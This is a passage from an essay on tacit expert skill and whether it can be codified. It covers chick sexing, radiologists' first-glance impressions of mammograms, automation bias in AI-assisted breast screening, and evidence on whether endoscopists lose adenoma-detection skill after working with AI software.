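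Chick sexing fits this account only in part. The model was a contrast between two shapes, the vocabulary included "watermelon" and "pine tree", and the instructions took one page. If the effort of writing instructions were the whole explanation, someone should have handed out such a page soon after the first American sexing schools opened in 1934. Perhaps nobody expected a page to work, which is why the word "perceived" matters. The benefit to a hatchery may also have been small, since trainees reached 95% accuracy within months anyway and the money depended on the last few percentage points. Sexers also had little reason to make their skill common. Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* gives a starting salary of $60,000, close to double what other hatchery workers earn. There is no evidence that sexers kept their method secret, but if they had, it would have been what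 Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

The information in Canfield's pictures had been in print since 1941, but it was useless to a reader who did not know where to look. Kimble describes Paul Duguid's more general objection that if every codebook needs another codebook to explain it, the explaining never ends. Here it ended quickly because the novices already knew what a ball looks like.

In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) object that Cowan and colleagues blur knowledge about the world with skill. The instruction sheet told readers what a male bead looks like, which is knowledge about the world, but it did not improve their skill at opening a chick's cloaca without hurting the bird.

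### Skills that would resist the same treatment

Biederman and Shiffrar succeeded partly because one strong cue decided most cases. Suppose a judgement rests on eleven independent cues, each right 60% of the time. A reader who learns one cue will be right 60% of the time. Following the majority of all eleven raises that to about 75%, but the reader has to check every cue on every item, which nobody can do in half a second. Biederman and Shiffrar also note that rules combining features are very hard to learn. An interview might still recover the cues, but Kahneman and Klein expect a formula to beat a person when cues are weak.

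Chick anatomy also stays the same, so a written description of the bead will be as accurate in fifty years as it is now, whereas a fraudster can change methods a week after an analyst has described them. Machine repair has a milder form of this problem, because many breakdowns are new in some respect. Cowan describes a French project to build an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, so that machine operators could do repairs themselves. The repairers started by asking whether a fault resembled one they had seen before, and the designers found this much harder to model than the machine. The finished program helped people who were already experts but was difficult for anyone else to use. Cowan was writing about programs built from explicit rules, and software that learns from examples does not depend in the same way on repairers' accounts of how they work.

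In another of Cowan's cases, a program that planned train routes through a busy French station produced plans much like the planners' own, but the planners said that checking one was more work than making one from scratch. They had to work out the logic of the program's plan, whereas they already understood the logic of a plan they had built. Codifying a skill can therefore make the reviewer's job harder.

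Researchers can also check a chick's sex by dissection. There is no comparable test for a moderator's judgement of banter, which draws on what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. Researchers could ask a moderator to circle the offending words in 18 posts, and they might well find a pattern. But they could test the resulting rule only against the judgement of other community members, who may disagree with one another and may change their minds within a year.

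## Mammography: the radiologist's first impression

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer one every few years to women without symptoms, and radiologists decide whether to clear each woman or recall her for more tests. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, many programmes have two radiologists read each examination independently, and a consensus conference sometimes follows. A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

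German screening found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) reviewed the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light between two screening rounds. In 82 of these cases, radiologists could see no sign of the disease even in hindsight.

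A written list of signs doesn't help with an image like that. But radiologists often say they get a feeling about a mammogram before they examine it, and researchers have tested whether this feeling carries information, including when the image has no specific sign to point to.

### Half a second

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 specialist readers, mostly radiologists, on 200 mammograms, each showing one breast. A cross directed the reader's eyes to the centre of the screen, the mammogram appeared for half a second, and then a white shape replaced it so that the reader could not keep processing it. The reader rated each mammogram from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal) and received no feedback.

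There were five kinds of image, with 40 of each. The normal images came from women who were still free of cancer two years later, and served as the comparison for the other four kinds. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

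| Kind of image | Median AUC | Lowest and highest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Breast with a visible, confirmed cancer | 0.813 | 0.654 to 0.918 |
| Scan two years before diagnosis, sign visible in hindsight | 0.648 | 0.476 to 0.746 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one | 0.642 | 0.479 to 0.729 |
| Scan two years before diagnosis, no visible sign | 0.555 | 0.450 to 0.674 |

The bottom row is surprising because 20 of the 23 readers had an AUC above 0.5 on images in which nobody could find a cancer. With 40 images of each kind, however, a single reader would need an AUC of about 0.63 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Only two readers did that well, so the evidence comes from the readers as a group.

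The effect is also small. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women with clear mammograms will have a cancer at the next screening round, and that a reader flags the 10% of the remaining women whose images feel most abnormal. If the ratings follow bell curves, a reader with an AUC of 0.555 would also flag about eight of the 60, compared with six if the reader flagged 10% of all the women at random.

Untrained people cannot do this. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) gave 23 psychology students a short presentation on mammograms and the common signs of abnormality. Overall, the students did no better than guessing, whether they had half a second or as much time as they wanted. The skill may still be teachable. The psychologists who looked at Canfield's chicks also failed until someone told them where to look, and nobody yet knows what to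 tell a student about the first impression.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. Brennan and colleagues cite research on women whom radiologists recalled because something felt wrong, even though the radiologists could not locate a cancer. Over the next three to ten years, these women were 1.4 to 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women whom radiologists had not recalled.

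### A fast search or a sense of texture

The first impression might just be the start of a search. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who in the 1970s studied how radiologists read chest X-rays, proposed that an expert compares the whole image with a mental picture of what is normal. The comparison picks out places that look wrong, and the expert then looks at them. If Kundel and Nodine are right, a radiologist with a bad feeling about an image should have some idea where the trouble is.

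Karla Evans, a psychologist who worked on several of these studies, proposed with colleagues that radiologists also pick up the texture of the whole breast, without linking it to a location. Brennan and colleagues compare this to glancing at a bookshelf. The glance may show that the shelf holds textbooks, and so probably no romance novels, but not where any particular book is.

In one of the Evans experiments, radiologists rated mammograms after a brief look and then marked the suspected abnormality on an outline of the breast. They rated the mammograms better than chance but located the abnormality no better than chance. The results for the healthy breast also support the texture explanation, because that breast had no lesion. Evans and colleagues even found a weak response to lesion-free patches taken from mammograms of a cancerous breast.

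Raat and colleagues review studies of which image property radiologists respond to. The studies measure performance with d′, the difference between the average ratings of normal and abnormal images, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76. Radiologists scored 1.06 on ordinary mammograms, 0.96 when only fine detail remained, and 0.26 when the experimenters blurred the detail away. The signal is therefore mostly in the fine detail of the tissue. Breast density, a known risk factor for cancer, does not explain the result, because it was only weakly related to the ratings and predicted abnormality less well than they did.

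Brennan and colleagues reasoned that a lucky glimpse of a lesion should be more common when the lesion is large or near the centre of the screen. They found no such pattern. But this test used the average ratings of only the two best readers, with 40 images of each kind, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Each account probably explains part of the signal. Readers did much better on breasts with a visible cancer than on the opposite breasts, so a lesion seems to add to the signal from texture. A colleague can check a suspicion that comes with a location, such as the bead Heimer Carlson could circle in a picture of a chick, but a radiologist responding to texture has no location to show. These researchers did not test whether the texture reminds a radiologist of a particular earlier patient, as a skin lesion can remind a dermatologist.

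### Asking the same reader twice

A reviewer who relies on an impression should have the same impression of the same image a month later. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) showed 39 readers the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. The median intraclass correlation (ICC) between a reader's first and second ratings was 0.52. Researchers often treat 0.6 as the minimum for a usable measure. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached it, and three of those exceeded 0.7. Agreement between different readers was poor, with an ICC of 0.31.

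Yet the readers' overall accuracy barely changed. Their average AUC for visible cancers was 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second. They caught a similar share of cancers each time, but often different ones. For earlier scans with no visible sign of cancer, the averages were 0.54 and 0.59. These findings only partly support the 2018 result, because the breast densities and tumour sizes match so closely that the researchers seem to have reused the images. Raat and colleagues also found a weak signal of this kind, using images from another collection.

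Averaging removes most of the noise. When Gandomkar and colleagues averaged all 39 readers' ratings of each image, the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.96. A standard formula, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, predicts how reliable an average of k readers will be if r is the agreement between single readers:

reliability = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.31, the formula gives the average rating a reliability of 0.47 for two readers, 0.69 for five and 0.82 for ten. For 39 readers it gives 0.95, close to what the researchers observed. One radiologist's glance is unreliable, but glances from ten radiologists take only five seconds of viewing time in total, plus the time to enter the ratings. The average measures the impression that the readers share, which may or may not be a sign of cancer.

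A strong impression that an image is abnormal deserves more weight than a weak one. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal in a session, 11 on average showed a visible cancer and two were normal. A random 20 would have included five of each. Among the 20 lowest-rated images, five showed a cancer and four were normal. A radiologist who senses that an image is abnormal therefore has a reason to look harder, but lacking that sense doesn't justify ending the search.

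It is hard to tell which radiologists have good first impressions without testing them. Gandomkar and colleagues classed a third of the readers as "gist experts" based on their accuracy. These experts were also more consistent than the others (a median ICC of 0.63 against 0.50), but had not been reading mammograms for longer. The one clear difference was that they spent more of their time (a median of 25% against 2.5%) on diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a lump or another specific concern. They may see more cancers in this work and learn sooner whether they were right, which Kahneman and Klein would want for learning an intuition. But the researchers compared nearly twenty characteristics, so this difference could be luck.

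More time doesn't seem to help much. Raat and colleagues compared 16 radiologists who saw each mammogram for half a second with 11 who could look for as long as they liked but were told to go by their first impression. The second group took 5.5 seconds on average, including the time to enter a rating, and did better on d′ but not reliably better on AUC. The researchers concluded that viewing time had no dramatic effect. The comparison is rough because the half-second group saw both breasts and the other group saw only one. Seeing both may help a reader notice asymmetry, which could have hidden some benefit of looking longer. The impression at least doesn't vanish after half a second, as some visual effects do.

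### Computing the impression

If the impression comes from texture, a computer should be able to measure it. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues tested this in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023). They collected half-second ratings of 4,191 mammograms from 13 of the gist experts and averaged them. A program calculated 130 features for each image, 20 describing the overall spread of light and dark and 110 describing how each pixel's brightness related to that of its neighbours. They then trained a model to tell the quarter of images with the highest average ratings from the quarter with the lowest.

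Across all kinds of image, the model's AUC was 0.79. It was 0.84 for earlier scans with a faint visible sign, 0.83 for those with no sign, 0.82 for normal images, and only 0.69 for visible cancers. Siviengphanom and colleagues think the last figure is low because the model had few low-rated cancers to learn from. Readers may also have been responding to the tumour itself, which statistics for the whole breast would largely miss. All the figures would probably be lower if the model had to classify the middle half of the images too.

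These image features partly codify a feeling that radiologists cannot explain. The most useful ones included the range of grey levels and "cluster shade", a measure of how symmetrically brightness is distributed. A machine can apply their exact formulas to any mammogram. A trainee can't do much with them, whereas the description "round like a watermelon" was enough for somebody examining a chick.

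The model predicts what radiologists feel, including when they are wrong. The study's counts show how well the feeling itself separated the women:

| Kind of image | Number | In the highest-rated quarter | In the lowest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 923 | 59% | 8% |
| Earlier scan, sign that warranted recall | 375 | 31% | 21% |
| Earlier scan, no visible sign | 755 | 12% | 29% |
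| Normal | 1,409 | 11% | 35% |

With 13 selected readers and far more images than in 2018, scans with an invisible future cancer were rated in the top quarter hardly more often than normal scans. A machine that copied these readers perfectly would therefore be of little use for predicting such cancers. Only 8% of visible cancers received the lowest ratings, so those ratings are more informative here than they were for single readers, which is probably another benefit of averaging.

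The first impression may be more useful for detecting cancers that are already present. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021) had 19 radiologists read 60 cases twice, once in half a second and once normally. For the cancers, the two sets of ratings did not correlate. A radiologist who missed a cancer in the normal reading might therefore have found it suspicious at first glance.

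The researchers multiplied each radiologist's normal rating by the first-impression rating. This raised the AUC by about 3% on average but lowered it for two of the 19 radiologists. When they averaged the ratings of all 19 before multiplying, the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.96. The normal ratings ran only from 1 to 5, so many cases tied. Multiplying by a number from 0 to 100 breaks ties, so even a mediocre second score could account for some of the individual gain.

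In a second experiment, 53 radiologists gave first impressions of 80 cases, and the researchers combined these with the output of a cancer-detection program. The program alone had an AUC of 0.79 and the average impression 0.76, while the two together reached 0.88. Adding a single radiologist's impressions helped less. The impressions of 34 of the 53 radiologists improved the program's performance, with an average gain of about 3%. These 34 included everyone whose impressions were clearly better than chance.

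Newer software may leave less room for improvement. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) reports AUCs of about 0.93 for several systems on Norwegian screening images. The 80 cases in the earlier experiment included 40 benign abnormalities and may have been harder, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The case for recording first impressions would be much stronger if they also improved the accuracy of these newer systems.

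### Working beside the software

Screening programmes have used AI that does not draw on the radiologist's first impression. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

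*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and they ruled out any increase above 18%. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

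So radiologists working with the software did at least as well as two radiologists, with much less labour. The trial did not test how well radiologists catch the software's mistakes, or whether they would still read mammograms as well if the software were taken away. Doctors who perform colonoscopies have had to face the second question too.

Experiments with wrong advice are less reassuring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% and 20% correctly.

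In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a real commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%.

The usual explanation is that readers stop searching when the software marks nothing, but the measured drop in searching seems small for so many missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues suggesting in their published study that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. Eye-tracking showed that fixations, or pauses of the gaze, on these cancers fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 a second. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25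 seconds for cases without prompts, and over that time the drop amounts to less than one fixation. Some readers may have looked at the lesion and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

The readers did not simply follow the AI either. On 14 cases where it raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided, but only two did after the AI displayed three false prompts. Readers were thus less inclined to recall women in both kinds of case. The reading with AI always came second, so part of the change could be that readers were more cautious about recalls the second time. The cases were also unusual because the researchers had deliberately selected AI errors for almost half the set.

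Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions, because an expert can inspect a false mark and reject it but has no mark to check when the AI misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a study of brain scans, inexperienced readers called 63% of cases unremarkable without AI but only 23% when the AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

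These experiments are compatible with the good results from Sweden. Suppose that software misses ten of every hundred cancers. If readers' sensitivity for those ten drops from 71% to 39%, they miss about three more cancers, but an improvement of four percentage points on the other ninety would make up for that. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that 12 radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI support. The radiologists also spent longer looking at the lesions, but their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%). The overall gain is real, but a programme that relies on its radiologists to catch what the software misses may get much less protection than their unaided skill would suggest.

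Checking only the category a radiologist assigns to a case may not reveal that a wrong AI estimate has influenced the patient's care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that residents categorised correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

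Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. This probably helps but does not fully protect them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of other kinds of X-ray, participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 among students.

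A radiologist's rating after a half-second look could provide a record that the software had not influenced. Brennan and colleagues suggest briefly showing the radiologist each case before the normal reading, then sending it to a second radiologist if the first impression of abnormality was strong but the report came back normal. They leave open whether the extra cancers found would justify the cost.

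## Colonoscopy: detection before and after doctors worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while looking for growths on the bowel wall. The most important growths are adenomas, some of which would become cancers if the endoscopist did not remove them. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. Hospitals can easily switch this software off, so researchers can study whether doctors who are used to its help still detect growths as well without it, a question the Swedish mammography trial left open.

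### What the detection rate measures

An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It is a proxy for recall, which can't be calculated because nobody knows how many adenomas each patient has. But if two endoscopists examine similar patients, the one with the lower rate is probably missing more. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Guidelines recommend a detection rate of at least 25%, and a higher rate predicts fewer cancers in the years after the examination.

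Endoscopists miss some adenomas because the camera never shows them, and others because they don't recognise what is on the screen. The detection rate therefore reflects both how thoroughly they examine the colon and how well they recognise adenomas. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think thoroughness is probably why the rate predicts cancer. If so, software that points out tiny adenomas already in view could raise the rate without preventing many cancers. Endoscopists recognise adenomas using what Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, call "tacit visual processing strategies", developed over years of practice.

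### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with it in place.

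| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine now does part of the work. If they are right, the software did not make up for the loss, since endoscopists found adenomas in fewer patients with its help than they had alone a few months earlier.

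But the bottom row also fits a simpler explanation. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates would be lower regardless of any change in the endoscopists' skill. The patients did change after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022. The suspension freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it.

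Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived. But the adjustment was fairly crude. It divided patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them. The researchers also didn't know how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera. If endoscopists were busier and hurried, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

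The detection rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues note that rates fell most at centres where they were initially high, which may be regression to the mean, because an unusually good few months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

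Another objection, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced lesions. This objection is weaker than it looks because adenomas per colonoscopy did drop, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was about as steep as the one in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are usually easier to see, so a loss of skill may affect their detection less.

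Among patients with at least one detected adenoma, the average number detected was 1.91 before doctors worked with AI and 1.92 after. If doctors became worse at spotting adenomas, this average should fall, but by a smaller proportion than the share of adenomas they miss. Suppose that 50 patients have one adenoma each and 50 have three. An endoscopist who finds them all averages 2.0 per patient. If the endoscopist starts missing one in five at random, ten of the patients with a single adenoma drop out of the calculation, and the average for the rest is about 1.8. The Polish data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.34, so they cannot rule out a decline of this size.

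### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before the software was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of the six had a higher rate after the removal than before the software was introduced, and the other three had a lower one.

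The seven less experienced endoscopists' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It was 36.3% after the software was removed, but this was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Several of these endoscopists did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the researchers could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the harm is real but temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on software that had not helped them. Most of the late-career endoscopists whom Barkun and colleagues interviewed in Canada had stopped using AI because they found the alerts distracting.

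A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. The endoscopists therefore alternated between aided and unaided work, as in Poland, but their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Those who started with a detection rate of 25% or more continued to improve. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

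The patients in the two sets of rooms may also have differed. Endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers argue that there were few cancers (31 and 16) and that unmeasured differences between patients are the more likely cause. If so, those differences could also have affected the comparison of detection rates.

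Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the endoscopists in the unaided group use it on other days and may have become worse without it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing US Veterans Health Administration facilities with and without the software. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that did not. However, the study did not measure how the endoscopists with AI performed when it was off.

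The Polish result is a warning that later research has not confirmed. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating in their reply to published letters.

### Fading, slackening and never learning

Even if the Polish fall in detection was real, the endoscopists may not have lost a skill. People can lose a skill because they stop practising it, but they can also keep the skill and pay less attention because a machine usually helps. Trainees may never acquire it. These problems can all produce the same low score, but they should differ in other ways.

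| | Skill fades | Attention slackens | Skill never acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk | Experts with little unaided practice | Anyone who usually has help | Trainees |
| When it appears | Gradually | Soon after the machine arrives | From the start of a career |
| Result on a test the person knows is a test | Poor | Close to normal | Poor |
| After the machine is removed | Slow recovery with practice | Quick recovery | No recovery without new training |

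Fading from lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the Polish result. The endoscopists had decades of experience, and in the three months after the software arrived they still did 648 colonoscopies without it, about four-fifths as many as before. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention, in which people who come to rely on a machine become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it.

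Some evidence supports this explanation. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they had AI assistance. But that experiment measured searching with the software on, and the Polish explanation requires the habit to persist when it is off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) comes closer to testing whether it does. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, those who had received AI help did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Giving up suggests a loss of effort rather than ability. However, the tasks included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, so the results may have little bearing on a visual skill practised for 28 years.

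A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI and regularly measure how well both groups detect adenomas without it. It would also record their eye movements and withdrawal times, and give them all the same set of videos with known adenomas. An endoscopist who did well on the videos but badly in the clinic would probably have a problem with attention or haste. Poor performance on both would cast doubt on their ability to recognize adenomas.

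### Trainees who never get the practice

Matthew Beane, who studies technology and work, investigated how surgeons learn to operate with robots. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane compared robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals over two years and conducted interviews at 13 more. The observations covered 94 operations and 478 hours, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

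In traditional open surgery, trainees learned well by taking on more and more of each operation. Robotic surgery gave them much less to do, because one surgeon at a console can control the instruments without a second pair of hands. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents "get ten to twenty times less practice". Only a small subset became skilled, and they did so through what Beane calls shadow learning in an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership. These are practices that go against the norms of training, which trainees pursue out of sight and others tolerate because they get results.

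These trainees lost their practice because the senior surgeon no longer needed their help, not because they had become dependent on a machine's advice. Other kinds of oversight could have the same problem if software cleared all the easy items and left only hard ones for senior reviewers, since newcomers would have nothing to learn on. Colonoscopy trainees are in a better position because they still handle the camera and look at the whole bowel, whether or not the software is on.

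The early evidence on doctors who trained with AI is encouraging. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each performed after training. The AI-trained group had a detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer withdrawing the camera, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts during training to inspect carefully. But each group had only three people, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

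Barkun and colleagues are more worried about beginners. They interviewed 13 endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every AI alert. They warn that relying heavily on AI may overshadow independent pattern recognition.

### Why a loss can go unnoticed

Colonoscopy guidelines set a minimum withdrawal time of six minutes, and anyone with a clock can check whether an endoscopist keeps to it. There is no comparable rule for recognising a faint growth, so endoscopists can't check how they search now against a written standard. Nobody notices a missed adenoma at the time, and any cancer that develops from it may take years to appear.

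That leaves only results to judge by, which takes many cases. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 colonoscopies each before the software arrived and 34 unaided ones afterwards. Over 42 colonoscopies, someone with a true detection rate of 28% can easily have a measured rate between 15% and 42% by chance. Reliably detecting a six-point fall in one person's rate would take about 800 colonoscopies before and 800 after, by a standard calculation.

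*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible way for AI to harm a learner's skills, because earlier assessments show what the person could do. The loss is visible only if someone continues to measure unaided work. If the software is always on, the recorded detection rate can rise while the endoscopist's own ability falls. GI & Hepatology News reports in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that the Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy the software for all its facilities. Unaided results there may therefore become scarce. Trainees have no earlier score to compare with. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports an editorial's warning that the software could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes it away.

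The standard detection rate can also miss the part of the skill that matters most, because it leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. These lesions look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Dominitz and colleagues found no improvement in detecting them with AI, so patients depend on the endoscopist's own eye. The Polish study used the standard rate, so it did not count them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that any deskilling might be greater for these lesions, because they take more mental effort to detect.

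If a whole department lost a tacit skill, it would also have no manual for relearning it. On Collins's account, its members would need contact with someone who still had the skill.

### Keeping the skill alive

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can attend to something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading. Overseeing the tool requires the same abilities.

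Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular periods of work or simulation with AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Nearly half of the later colonoscopies in Poland were already unaided, and if the fall was real, that much practice did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists had a similar arrangement and showed no fall. Neither study tested whether unaided work helps by comparing it with constant use of AI.

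The remedy also has to suit the cause. Unaided practice should help if a skill is fading, but it may do little for people who have the skill and aren't concentrating. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori mention cognitive forcing, techniques that make people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. One way is to make help less convenient. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. They may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. Delaying help would also be awkward in a colonoscopy, because the camera might have moved on by the time the alert appeared.

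A programme can teach trainees with AI and test them without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised robot-assisted stitching of kidney wounds on a training model while software showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still outperformed a control group in three sessions without the guidance, which suggests they had learned the movements and were not just following the display.

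Kasneci and Kasneci proposed planting errors to measure human oversight. Nobody can plant an adenoma in a patient, but a hospital could mix video clips of known adenomas with clips of healthy bowel and show them to its endoscopists before it introduces the software and every year afterwards. Everyone would see the same cases, so a change in skill would be easier to detect than in clinic results. But people concentrate when they know they are being tested, so the clips would reveal a loss of skill better than lapses in attention. To measure attention, a second endoscopist could re-examine a few patients immediately after an ordinary colonoscopy and count what the first had missed, although those patients would have to agree to a longer procedure.

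## Content moderation at Meta: from gut feeling to rules to AI

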